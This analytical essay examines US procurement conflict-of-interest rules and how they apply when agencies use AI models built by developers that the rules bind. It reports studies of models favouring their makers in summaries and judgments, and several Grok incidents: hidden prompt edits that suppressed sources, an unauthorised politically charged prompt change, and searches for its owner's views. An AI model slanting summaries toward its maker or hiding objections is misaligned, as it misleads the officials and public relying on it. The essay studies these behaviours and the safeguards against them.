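An agency can still hire a company with a conflict if it obtains a waiver. The agency head, or a delegate no lower than the head of the contracting activity, may waive the rules after determining that applying them would not be in the government's interest. The request must be in writing and state the extent of the conflict. It goes into the contract file, but the subpart does not require the agency to publish it or tell the people who will use the advice. A department could knowingly take advice on ferries from a shipbuilder's subsidiary without the official who reads the report knowing of the connection.

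### Firewalls, and contractors that judge their own products

Companies with a conflict of interest often offer to set up a firewall, which the 2025 proposal defines as a barrier against the unauthorised flow of information. A firewall may combine separate offices, restricted computer access, nondisclosure agreements and independent pay arrangements.

A firewall can fix unequal access because the harm depends on information reaching the wrong people. If the staff who process the naval base's invoices cannot pass the prices to the colleagues who write the cleaning bid, those colleagues know no more than rival bidders do. The agency can partly check this by looking at who had accounts on which system.

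A firewall between the ferry consultants and the shipyard doesn't remove the conflict, because the consultants already know that their parent company builds ferries and can work out what it would like them to recommend. Paying them independently of shipyard profits might help a little, since they would have less to gain personally, but the parent still decides who runs the consultancy. GAO has treated firewalls as close to irrelevant where objectivity is the problem, because the conflict attaches to the organisation and not to particular employees.

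The most direct conflict arises when a contractor judges its own product. *Subpart 9.5* forbids agencies to hire a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or those of a competitor, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". It covers competitors' offers because a contractor gains as much by marking down a rival as by marking up itself. The rule is weakened by its failure to define those safeguards. It also covers only the evaluation of offers, so it would apply if the ferry consultancy scored bids from shipyards, but does not clearly apply when the consultancy advises on whether to buy ferries at all. The rule governs contractors hired as evaluators, but no federal acquisition rule yet governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

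In *Aetna*, a firm helping a military health programme evaluate bids had a conflict of interest because one bidder proposed to use the firm's affiliate as a subcontractor. GAO upheld the losing bidder's protest without requiring it to prove that the evaluators had actually skewed a score, which would have been almost impossible from outside.

### What counts as a hard fact

A company that loses a contract can challenge the award by filing a bid protest with GAO or suing in the Court of Federal Claims, but it has to offer "hard facts," not just suspicion. The phrase goes back to *CACI v. United States* (1983), in which a trial court had blocked a Justice Department award partly because an executive of the winning company had once worked with officials who evaluated the bids. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed because the trial court had inferred wrongdoing from suspicion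 and innuendo.

*Turner Construction v. United States* (2011) shows how much evidence a conflict-of-interest finding can require. Turner won an Army contract to build a hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia, with the architects Ellerbe Becket as its design subcontractor. During the competition, the engineering group AECOM was in talks to buy Ellerbe Becket, and an AECOM subsidiary had helped the Army prepare the procurement. GAO found both biased ground rules and unequal access, and the Army terminated Turner's contract on GAO's recommendation. The courts sided with Turner. The two parent organisations had held merger talks, but nobody had shown that useful inside information had reached the people who designed Turner's bid, or that the subsidiary had been in a position to skew the competition for Ellerbe Becket's benefit.

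A protester must establish the conflict with hard facts but need not show that it changed anything, which makes a large difference in cases of impaired objectivity. In the ferry case, a protester could cite documents showing who owned the consultancy and how its contract was worded, without showing that any sentence in the report was slanted. Once the protester establishes such facts, GAO generally presumes that the conflict did harm unless the record shows otherwise.

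The 2025 proposal would write the standard into the FAR. An officer should not disqualify a company on "mere innuendo and supposition unsupported by the record", or because of an advantage that is speculative or too remote. Alleging that a contractor could theoretically act in bad faith would not be enough either. This seems fair, since any contractor could. It also means that a company's ability to slant its work, however easily, would not count as a conflict unless the company had some interest or incentive to do so.

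Protests also require standing, which in practice only a bidder with a real chance of winning the contract has. Citizens who object to a conflicted adviser cannot protest. If only one company wanted the work, or the contract was too small to justify hiring a lawyer, the contracting officer's judgment is likely to be the only check.

### The unfinished rewrite

Subpart 9.5 implements a 1988 statute, and its first example concerns submarine powerplants. Officials have been trying to replace it for more than fifteen years. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed new rules in April 2011 but withdrew them in March 2021 without finalizing them. Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) notes that the 2011 draft already contained much of the later proposal, including standard contract clauses and permission for agencies to accept some risk of impaired objectivity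 without a formal waiver.

Congress enacted the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act on December 27, 2022. The Act left the standards to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which it ordered to define the three kinds of organizational conflict of interest, give examples that reflect contractors' relationships with public, private, domestic and foreign bodies, and draft clauses that require contractors to disclose relevant information. It also singled out cases in which a regulator hires a consultancy whose employees are also working for a company that the regulator oversees.

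The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Council published a proposed rule on organizational conflicts of interest (OCIs) on January 15, 2025. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* describes it as a full rewrite that would codify much of the "common law" built up in protest decisions. The new definition of an OCI covers a company or affiliate whose other activities or relationships impair its objectivity or give it an unfair competitive advantage. It lists two sources of unfair advantage, biased ground rules and unequal access. The rule would also move the OCI coverage from FAR Part 9, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on business ethics.

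The proposal would have required much more of vendors. If the officer saw a potential conflict, each bidder would have to disclose all relevant information about it, explain how it would address the conflict, and affirm that to the best of its knowledge it had left nothing out. A contractor that discovered a new conflict after the award would have five days to report it in writing. An approved mitigation plan would become part of the contract, so ignoring it would be a breach. The burden looks modest, since the drafting agencies expected about 1,780 bidders a year to make these initial disclosures, at an hour for each response.

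In other respects the proposal was looser than existing law. Under current case law, the officer must find that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. The proposal would let the officer accept a risk of impaired objectivity if the risk seemed manageable and the benefit of hiring the company outweighed it. It allowed no such discretion for unfair competitive advantage, presumably because biased advice hurts mainly the agency, which may choose to accept it, while a rigged competition also hurts the other bidders. That reasoning holds less well when the advice concerns the public, who had no say in accepting the risk.

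The proposal also exempted purchases at or below the government's threshold for simplified buying, and commercial products, including off-the-shelf items. It still covered commercial services, where the council argued that many conflicts arise. Services made up 61% of the larger contracts that agencies awarded under commercial procedures in fiscal year 2023. Whether the rules apply to subscription software could therefore depend on whether it counts as a product or a service.

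The government then began rewriting the whole regulation. Executive Order 14275 set a policy of keeping only provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound procurement, and the council started the "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul" in 2025. The council first issued model "deviations", replacement texts that agencies could adopt before the FAR was formally changed. It issued the replacement for Part 9 on August 21, 2025, according to its notice, *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025).

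That replacement, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps subpart 9.5 almost word for word, mostly changing "shall" to "must". It retains the two principles, the waiver, the rule on evaluators and the submarine example, but does not include the definitions from January 2025. The Defense Department has used this text instead of the codified version since February 17, 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the overhaul's deviations, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

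The new Part 3 also omits the proposal. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that the council left it to a different rulemaking, and Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the council planned to issue a policy on the subject later.

The overhaul's second phase turns the deviations into formal rules. The council proposed a new Part 3 in June 2026, with mainly stylistic changes. It proposed a new Part 9 on September 18, in the second of three planned sets of proposals, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The public had until October 19 to comment, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes that 31-day window as tight for a rewrite on this scale.

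An agency that buys advice still works under subpart 9.5, in either its codified form or the nearly identical overhauled one. The council appears to have neither adopted nor formally abandoned the January 2025 proposal. The proposal could return, since the 2022 Act still requires new rules and the council has used the overhaul to take up other unfinished work. Its June proposal for Part 40, on security and supply chains, included seven open cases. Until something replaces subpart 9.5, the three kinds of OCI depend largely on protest decisions, and whether a vendor has to declare its interests depends on which agency is buying.

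### Europe and Britain start from the buyer

EU and British procurement rules chiefly cover conflicts of interest among the people who run the purchase, whereas the American rules cover those of the company that wins it. The EU rule is Article 24 of the 2014 public procurement directive, which member states apply through their own laws. The British rules are in Part 5 of the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025.

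| | US: subpart 9.5 | EU: Article 24 | UK: Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | The contractor's, including those that arise through affiliates | Those of the buyer's staff, and of staff at a firm running the purchase for it, if they can influence the outcome | Those of ministers and anyone else acting for the buyer, including outsiders who influence its decisions |
| Who must find or disclose them | The contracting officer; contractors where an agency's own clause requires it | The buyer, under national law; a standard form also asks bidders whether they know of a conflict | The buyer, which must prepare a conflicts assessment before it advertises the contract and keep it under review |
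| What follows if nobody resolves the conflict | The officer withholds the award or seeks a waiver; a losing bidder can protest | The buyer may exclude the bidder if no milder measure would work; rivals can go to a national review body or court | The buyer must exclude a supplier whose unfair advantage it cannot remove; suppliers can sue |

The British rules require more procedure than the American ones. A British buyer has to assess conflicts in every covered procurement. If a reasonable person might wrongly suspect a conflict, the buyer also has to record the steps it took to show that none exists. An American contracting officer doesn't have to document anything about conflicts unless there is a substantive issue.

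Neither European system has an exact equivalent of impaired objectivity. The EU directive comes closest in Article 58, which allows a buyer to treat a bidder as professionally unfit if it has conflicting interests that may harm its performance of the contract. A European agency could, but need not, use that power to turn away the shipbuilder's consultancy. Under Part 5, the consultancy's ownership would clearly matter if the consultancy helped a British authority write the specification for new ferries and its parent then bid to build them. It is much less clear that Part 5 would apply to the consultancy if the authority asked only whether to repair its old ferries, took the advice to replace them and bought from an unrelated yard.

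## Do those rules reach a vendor whose model gives the advice?

As written, the American conflict-of-interest rules could apply to a vendor whose model gives advice, because they cover every kind of purchase and any conflicting role that might bias a contractor's judgment. In practice they probably miss most cases. Contracting officers look for conflicts when they buy something, but staff may use a chatbot months later for a task that nobody had in mind at the time.

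### What developers stand to gain or lose

The federal government is both a customer of the AI companies and their regulator. In the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that the executive branch can take away deals such as the ones the Pentagon signed with four developers in 2025. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, which affects developers' data centres abroad as well as their Chinese competitors. The government also brings antitrust cases, and Google lost one over its search engine in 2024. A law on safety testing, or on who pays when a model causes harm, would change every developer's costs.

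Companies and their leaders spend heavily to influence these decisions. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts to political groups before the 2026 midterms from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and a few executives and investors. The largest network, Leading the Future, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker of campaign filings. Meta funds its own committees, including one with $45 million and one with $20 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action.

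The two networks want different laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework that would override state rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). The two sides spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a losing candidate for Congress who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites these figures from The Intercept.

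A developer may benefit from stricter rules as well as weaker ones. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed his call for a slowdown two months earlier. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. Critics who say this usually argue that large developers can afford to comply and small rivals can't. Amodei may simply think the risks are real. An official reading a model's summary can't determine the developer's motive, and so can't easily predict whether a slant would favor stricter or weaker rules.

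Some owners also have political commitments beyond AI. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, backed Donald Trump in 2024 and then led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Amodei backed Kamala Harris. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen worries about federal staff using xAI's Grok, which critics have faulted for answers that match Musk's opinions.

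### Do models favour their makers?

Several models favour the company that made them, but the measured effects are mostly small. Nobody seems to have published a test using a real regulatory task.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was. The researchers then measured how much more favourable each model was towards its own company, after adjusting for how favourable the model was in general and how bad each story was. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the most possible), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect. The xAI result amounts to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and the OpenAI result to about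 0.14.

For one question, Finke and Casper gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, adding that "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." They picked this answer because it was unusually favourable, so it illustrates the slant but does not show its usual size. At all four companies whose models showed a slant, the newest model was the least partial. Developers may be reducing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

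*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to summarising comments, because the models had to choose documents and describe them. A user who was deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one asked for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. The researchers varied only the names of the two companies. Claude Fable 5 cited one paper, on how employees can reshape their jobs, in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of that paper averaged 60 in the first case and 53 in the second, on a scale where 100 means that a summary argues strongly for leaving.

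All the Claude models in that test leaned towards Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers had developed their tests mainly on Claude, so comparisons between companies are unfair to Claude. The result still matters for an agency, because the paper exists and each summary of it could be defensible by itself.

In a second experiment, the same team asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers. One model had written all four, and the researchers labelled them at random with the names of different models. On a set of mathematics questions, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time, when chance would give 25% for each. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets of questions.

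Some of this favouritism may arise simply because a model is told its name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were a fictional system called Kingo, and the models then preferred Kingo's equally fictional maker. A line in the system prompt that identifies the model could therefore produce a bias that nobody at the company wanted. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models writing code also favoured particular service providers and sometimes replaced the service a user had chosen.

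None of these studies shows that a company intended the bias. That matters less under conflict-of-interest rules, because they concern a contractor's interests rather than its intentions.

### A rule that binds the model's maker

Suppose a federal agency proposes requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents within three days. It receives 4,000 public comments. Staff use a model made by one of the developers the rule would bind. The model sorts the comments by topic, marks each as for or against, summarises every topic and drafts replies.

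Agencies already use AI for all of these tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool that identifies whether a commenter supports a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses one that categorises comments and detects their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. A regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is piloting a tool that summarises comments and drafts responses, National Law Review reports. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) adds that the Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to write proposed rules with Gemini.

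Sorting comments has legal consequences. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules, requires an agency to respond to all significant comments, as a post on the law blog Notice & Comment explains. Suppose a hospital describes in detail how a model's failure harmed patients over a single weekend, and the model sorting the comments files this under "general support". The official who must decide whether three days is too long may never see it. A slanted model could also help its developer by hiding an objection to the rule, because a court may strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer a serious objection.

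Before AI, contractors did this work by photocopying comments, clipping them out and sorting them into categories, according to Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, who spoke on a panel that Government Executive covered. The table compares the model with a consultancy that does the same job and is owned by an AI developer.

| Step | Consultancy owned by a developer | Developer's own model |
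|---|---|---|
| The agency defines the work | The contract names the analysis of comments. The OCI rules apply, and they list consulting among the likeliest sources of conflict. | The contract names licences for a general tool. The OCI rules apply to that purchase, but nothing in it mentions comments. |
| The officer looks for a conflict | The officer has the proposed rule in view and can see that it would bind the parent company. | The officer may have bought the licences a year before the agency proposed the rule. |
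| The officer deals with the conflict | The officer can exclude the firm, give the sensitive part to someone else or seek a waiver. | The officer has nothing to decide unless staff report the new use. |
| The comments are ready for sorting | The firm works under whatever conditions the officer set. | Staff upload the comments, with no further OCI check. |
| Somebody objects | A losing bidder can protest and cite the firm's ownership as a hard fact. | Nobody bid for this task, so nobody can protest. A commenter can challenge the finished rule in court under the APA. |

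The developer's stake would be at least as easy to prove as the consultancy's, since the text of the proposed rule is enough to show it. The rules fail here mainly because they don't require anyone to ask whether the developer has a stake.

### Where the rules could miss the developer

An agency that buys chatbot licences may not think of itself as buying advice. It will probably use FAR Part 12, the fast route for commercial purchases and the most common way for federal agencies to buy AI. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, Goodwin and Salem argue that Part 12 leaves agencies poorly placed to demand anything other customers don't get, such as details of a model's training. But the conflict rules still apply. Subpart 9.5, published as the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026), is "not limited to any particular kind of acquisition".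 For now, the problem lies more in agencies' habits than in the law, though the exemption for commercial products in the January 2025 proposal could have created a legal gap.

The difficulty is more serious when an agency buys through a reseller, because the reseller is then the contractor, and a rule on incident reports doesn't bind it. The 2025 proposal extends the concept of impaired objectivity to a contractor's affiliates, but a company doesn't become a developer's affiliate just by selling its product. According to the Federal Register notice, the proposed duty to report new conflicts would have applied to larger subcontracts, except those for commercial products or services.

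The same thing can happen when an independent consultancy holds the contract. *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026), a paper by the consulting firm Cadmus, promotes AI for this work. An officer could check such a firm's owners and clients thoroughly without learning whose model sorts the comments. The general definition of an OCI arguably covers this case, because it includes a contractor's relationships with others, and a reseller or consultancy that depends on one developer has such a relationship. That reading seems fair, but it requires an officer to check more than the company that signed the contract.

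In the example, the developer has a stake in the rule, not in another contract. Subpart 9.5 covers this fairly well, because it aims to prevent conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment and doesn't require the bias to lead to more government business. Its example of a contractor that processes licence applications for a regulator is about loyalty to private clients. The 2025 proposal is more explicit. It lists, as an example of impaired objectivity, a contractor that helps an agency develop "policies or regulatory procedures" that may later govern the contractor. The proposal is not in force, but it shows that the drafting agencies thought a stake in policy belonged in that category.

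However, the usual remedy, restricting the contractor's future contracts, is poorly suited to this case. A developer barred from the agency's next ten purchases would still gain from a weaker rule on incident reports.

The largest gap is general-purpose use, which existing language does the least to cover. The contracting officer analyses a planned purchase, but staff can use a chatbot for thousands of tasks that no purchase describes. Even the proposed duty to report new conflicts would help only if the vendor knew what staff were doing, and an agency has good reasons to keep that private. The FAR governs executive agencies, not Congress, so none of its OCI rules apply to a House aide who asks ChatGPT about the AI Kill Switch Act.

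The 2025 proposal lists analysis and recommendations among the tasks that could require subjective judgment. Summarising 4,000 comments surely belongs there, since the software determines which comments get a heading and which get half a line. A developer could object that it sells a tool and that the agency's staff do the analysis. Nobody thinks Microsoft has a conflict of interest when government lawyers draft an antitrust complaint against it in Word. The objection is good where the model only corrects spelling or removes duplicates, but it fails where the model summarises, because Word does nothing comparable.

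The EPA makes a related argument in its inventory of AI systems, where it classes its regional pilot as not high impact because the output is not the "principal basis" for decisions. That classification does not concern conflicts of interest, but an officer might be tempted to apply the same reasoning to them. A summary can shape a decision without being its principal basis if it is the only account of the comments that the official reads.

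### Disclosure, recusal, a rival's model and human review

The simplest remedy is for the agency to name the developer whose model processed the comments and disclose that the rule would bind that developer. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests that members of the public also ask which product the agency used, how the agency bought it, what the prompts and outputs were, what checks staff made, and whether outsiders developed or modified the system. He argues that the APA already requires agencies to reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions in any computer model they use, but concedes that this duty may not cover every use of AI.

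Disclosure would help a suspicious commenter look for omissions, but it wouldn't remove the slant. When the job offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers, and its answers still leaned towards Anthropic. An official who knew of the conflict would not know how far to correct for the slant. Some interests are also hidden. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) notes that a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future does not have to name its donors, and Public First Action has received $30 million from undisclosed sources.

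Recusal is a stronger measure, under which the agency would keep a model away from any matter that affects its maker, much as a judge steps aside from a case about a company whose shares the judge owns. This works well when only one company has a stake. Lawyers preparing an antitrust case against Google, for example, can easily avoid Gemini. The incident rule, however, would bind every frontier developer, so recusal would exclude all the leading models and leave staff with older software or reading by hand.

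A recusal rule also needs a limit, because decisions about electricity prices, copyright and immigration all affect AI companies. A workable rule might cover only cases to which the model's developer is a party and regulations that impose duties specifically on AI developers. To apply it, the agency would have to know which model it was using, and that is not obvious in a product such as Copilot, which may run Claude.

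A second model from a rival company would let the agency check the first without losing speed. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use systems from more than one company, much as agencies can consult more than one contractor. Suppose 1,000 of the comments favour strict reporting, and each of two models misses a fifth of them. If the models' omissions are unrelated, both miss only about 40 of the same comments (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2), and staff can find those that only one model missed by checking where the two disagree. If both models miss the same 200 comments, all 200 stay missing, and the models' agreement makes the summary look more reliable than it is.

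Rival companies' models might well overlook the same comments if those companies would all have to file incident reports. The models may also share a bias towards the AI industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly rank AI first when asked for recommendations in several domains. A rival's model should be more useful on questions that divide the companies, such as whether federal law should override state rules.

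Hiding names takes little extra work. In Betley and colleagues' grading experiment, the bias disappeared from both agents when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers, not the labels. An agency could similarly replace company names in the comments before a model reads them, though it could not hide that the rule concerns AI developers.

Human review helps only if the reviewers read the comments themselves, since a polished summary doesn't show what it leaves out. Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the AI. According to Goodwin and Salem, when DOGE used SweetREX, an AI tool built mainly on Gemini, to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with it. Another post on Notice & Comment, about evaluating bids, warns that under time pressure, a tool meant to support decisions can end up making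 them.

Staff could check a random sample. If the model misfiled one comment in twenty, a sample of 200 from the 4,000 would contain about ten errors, enough to expose a widespread slant. But the sample would probably miss a single important comment. If only one engineer explains why three days is too long, the sample has a 5% chance of including that comment, and the agency's duty to respond depends on a comment's content, not on how many people sent it. To be fairly sure of catching it, staff would have to set aside the form letters and read every distinct submission. Cadmus counts about 1,700 distinct submissions for one EPA rule on drinking water.

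## What have developers changed in deployed models, and how did it come out?

Developers have changed how models already in public use answer political questions, sometimes overnight. In most known cases, users or journalists noticed within days, usually because the results were absurd or because they could read the instruction that caused them. Most of the political cases involve xAI's chatbot Grok. No public case seems to show a developer secretly slanting a model to get a particular law passed or win a particular contract.

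### Grok and the sources that named Musk

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. When users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network Musk also owns, it named Musk and Donald Trump. Users then found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

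The line in the system prompt changed which sources the model used, so its answers left out reports that named either man.

The line had probably been live for a few days at most, since Grok 3 was about a week old. xAI had left the prompt readable, so users could quote the line to the company. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) notes that the same prompt told Grok never to display the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and chief engineer, replied that this instruction was only meant to keep the text from accidentally appearing in answers.

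Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He wrote that the employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once users complained.

xAI admitted that the instruction existed and that its review had failed. Outsiders can only infer whether anyone senior wanted the change, and they have only Babuschkin's word that nobody did. Even if his account is true, it is hardly reassuring, because it means one fairly new employee could change what Grok's users read about the president.

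It is less clear why Grok's answer changed later. In April, The Decoder asked it again who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both answered that this was difficult to identify, and rephrasing the question made no difference. According to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The Decoder inferred that the company had altered the model by some other means, such as further training. That is plausible, but a model that searches the web can also change its answer because the web has changed, and retraining for one purpose often shifts answers on other subjects. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about its other controls.

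### The "white genocide" replies

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, the largely unsupported claim that white farmers there are the victims of a campaign of racial killing. Users had asked about the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary, and a picture of a dog. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes a *Wired* report that Grok did the same when asked about proposed cuts to Medicaid.

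Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, documented the replies the same day. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced them. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published an explanation. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the text. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". This person had got round the company's review of prompt changes. xAI restored the old prompt and promised tighter checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on the code-sharing site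 GitHub.

The statement did not name the person, quote the instruction or explain how anyone had evaded the review. Many observers suspected Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares such claims and shared several more just after the incident. The Trump administration had also just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. This is evidence of a motive, and Musk had the power to order the change, but nothing public shows that he did.

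Grok's own statements shouldn't count as evidence either way. Some of its replies to users blamed a "rogue employee", and one reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci contained a purported text of the instruction. Chatbots often produce made-up details about how they work, and the "rogue employee" story could have come from posts on X.

A day after the change, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the instruction, which was written for another topic but reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. xAI had not confirmed the connection by May 19. By May 21, Grok was answering questions on both subjects using mainstream academic sources.

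### The July prompt and the antisemitic posts

The July case began in June 2025, when a user on X objected that Grok had described right-wing violence in America as deadlier than left-wing violence. Several studies support Grok's claim. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly, and over the holiday weekend the company updated Grok's published instructions, according to PolitiFact.

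The new system prompt instructed Grok to assume that the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Users noticed its answers shift to the right within about two days. Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that Grok had answered one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

The same week, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X, where users could see the problem without testing for it. xAI took the bot offline for a time, removed the instructions it held responsible and apologised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that, according to xAI, an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and made Grok mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.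 The company said the underlying model was not the cause.

xAI thus admitted that its own instructions had caused the posts, but described their presence as a mistake. The mistake cannot cover everything. The line about political incorrectness followed a public promise by the owner, and the revised prompt kept a version of it, now on condition that "empirical evidence" supported the claim. The most reasonable reading is that xAI wanted the move to the right and did not want the antisemitism.

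Musk complained that weekend that it was hard to make Grok less "woke" without turning it into "mechahitler". Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treats this as an admission that he wants the model to reject established facts. He didn't say that, but he was replying to a user who had complained about three answers that Techdirt considers accurate, including one on climate change.

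### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and within a day or two users saw it looking up what Musk thought. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he bought a subscription to check and got the result on his first attempt. He asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

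Others found the same behaviour. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the conflict, 54 of the 64 sources it cited concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that TechCrunch saw similar searches on immigration and abortion. But the behaviour was inconsistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and chose "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long comparison of arguments on both sides.

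xAI's system prompt did not call for these searches or mention Musk, and it told Grok to look for sources representing all parties. The searches still look like steering at the search layer. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. His explanation fits the later experiment with the fictional system Kingo, in which models came to prefer a company merely because the prompt named it as their maker.

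xAI's own account, published on July 15, was close to Willison's. The company said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. That was a patch. A developer's note in the prompt said that a fix to the model itself was in the works, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

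Techdirt reported that a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had seen Grok try to conceal the search, and concluded that xAI meant to deceive its users. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. If Willison and xAI are right, nobody chose the searches, so they were not steering under the definition used so far, though they could still have misled a reader. Users found out only because Grok 4 displayed its reasoning and search terms; otherwise Willison would have seen only its one-word answer, "Israel".

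### Newspaper tests of Grok's politics

The New York Times tried to measure how Grok's answers had changed, which screenshots of single answers can't show. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Through Grok's API, the reporters asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They did this under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, which let them recreate Grok's earlier behaviour.

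Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016, saying it could not answer "without neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the data pointed to the left. On July 8, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but on July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mostly those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

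The method isolates the system prompt well. As long as the model stays the same, a difference between two versions must come from the prompts or from chance variation between runs. For the same reason, the method would miss any changes xAI had made to the weights. It also requires the old prompts, which xAI had been publishing only since May.

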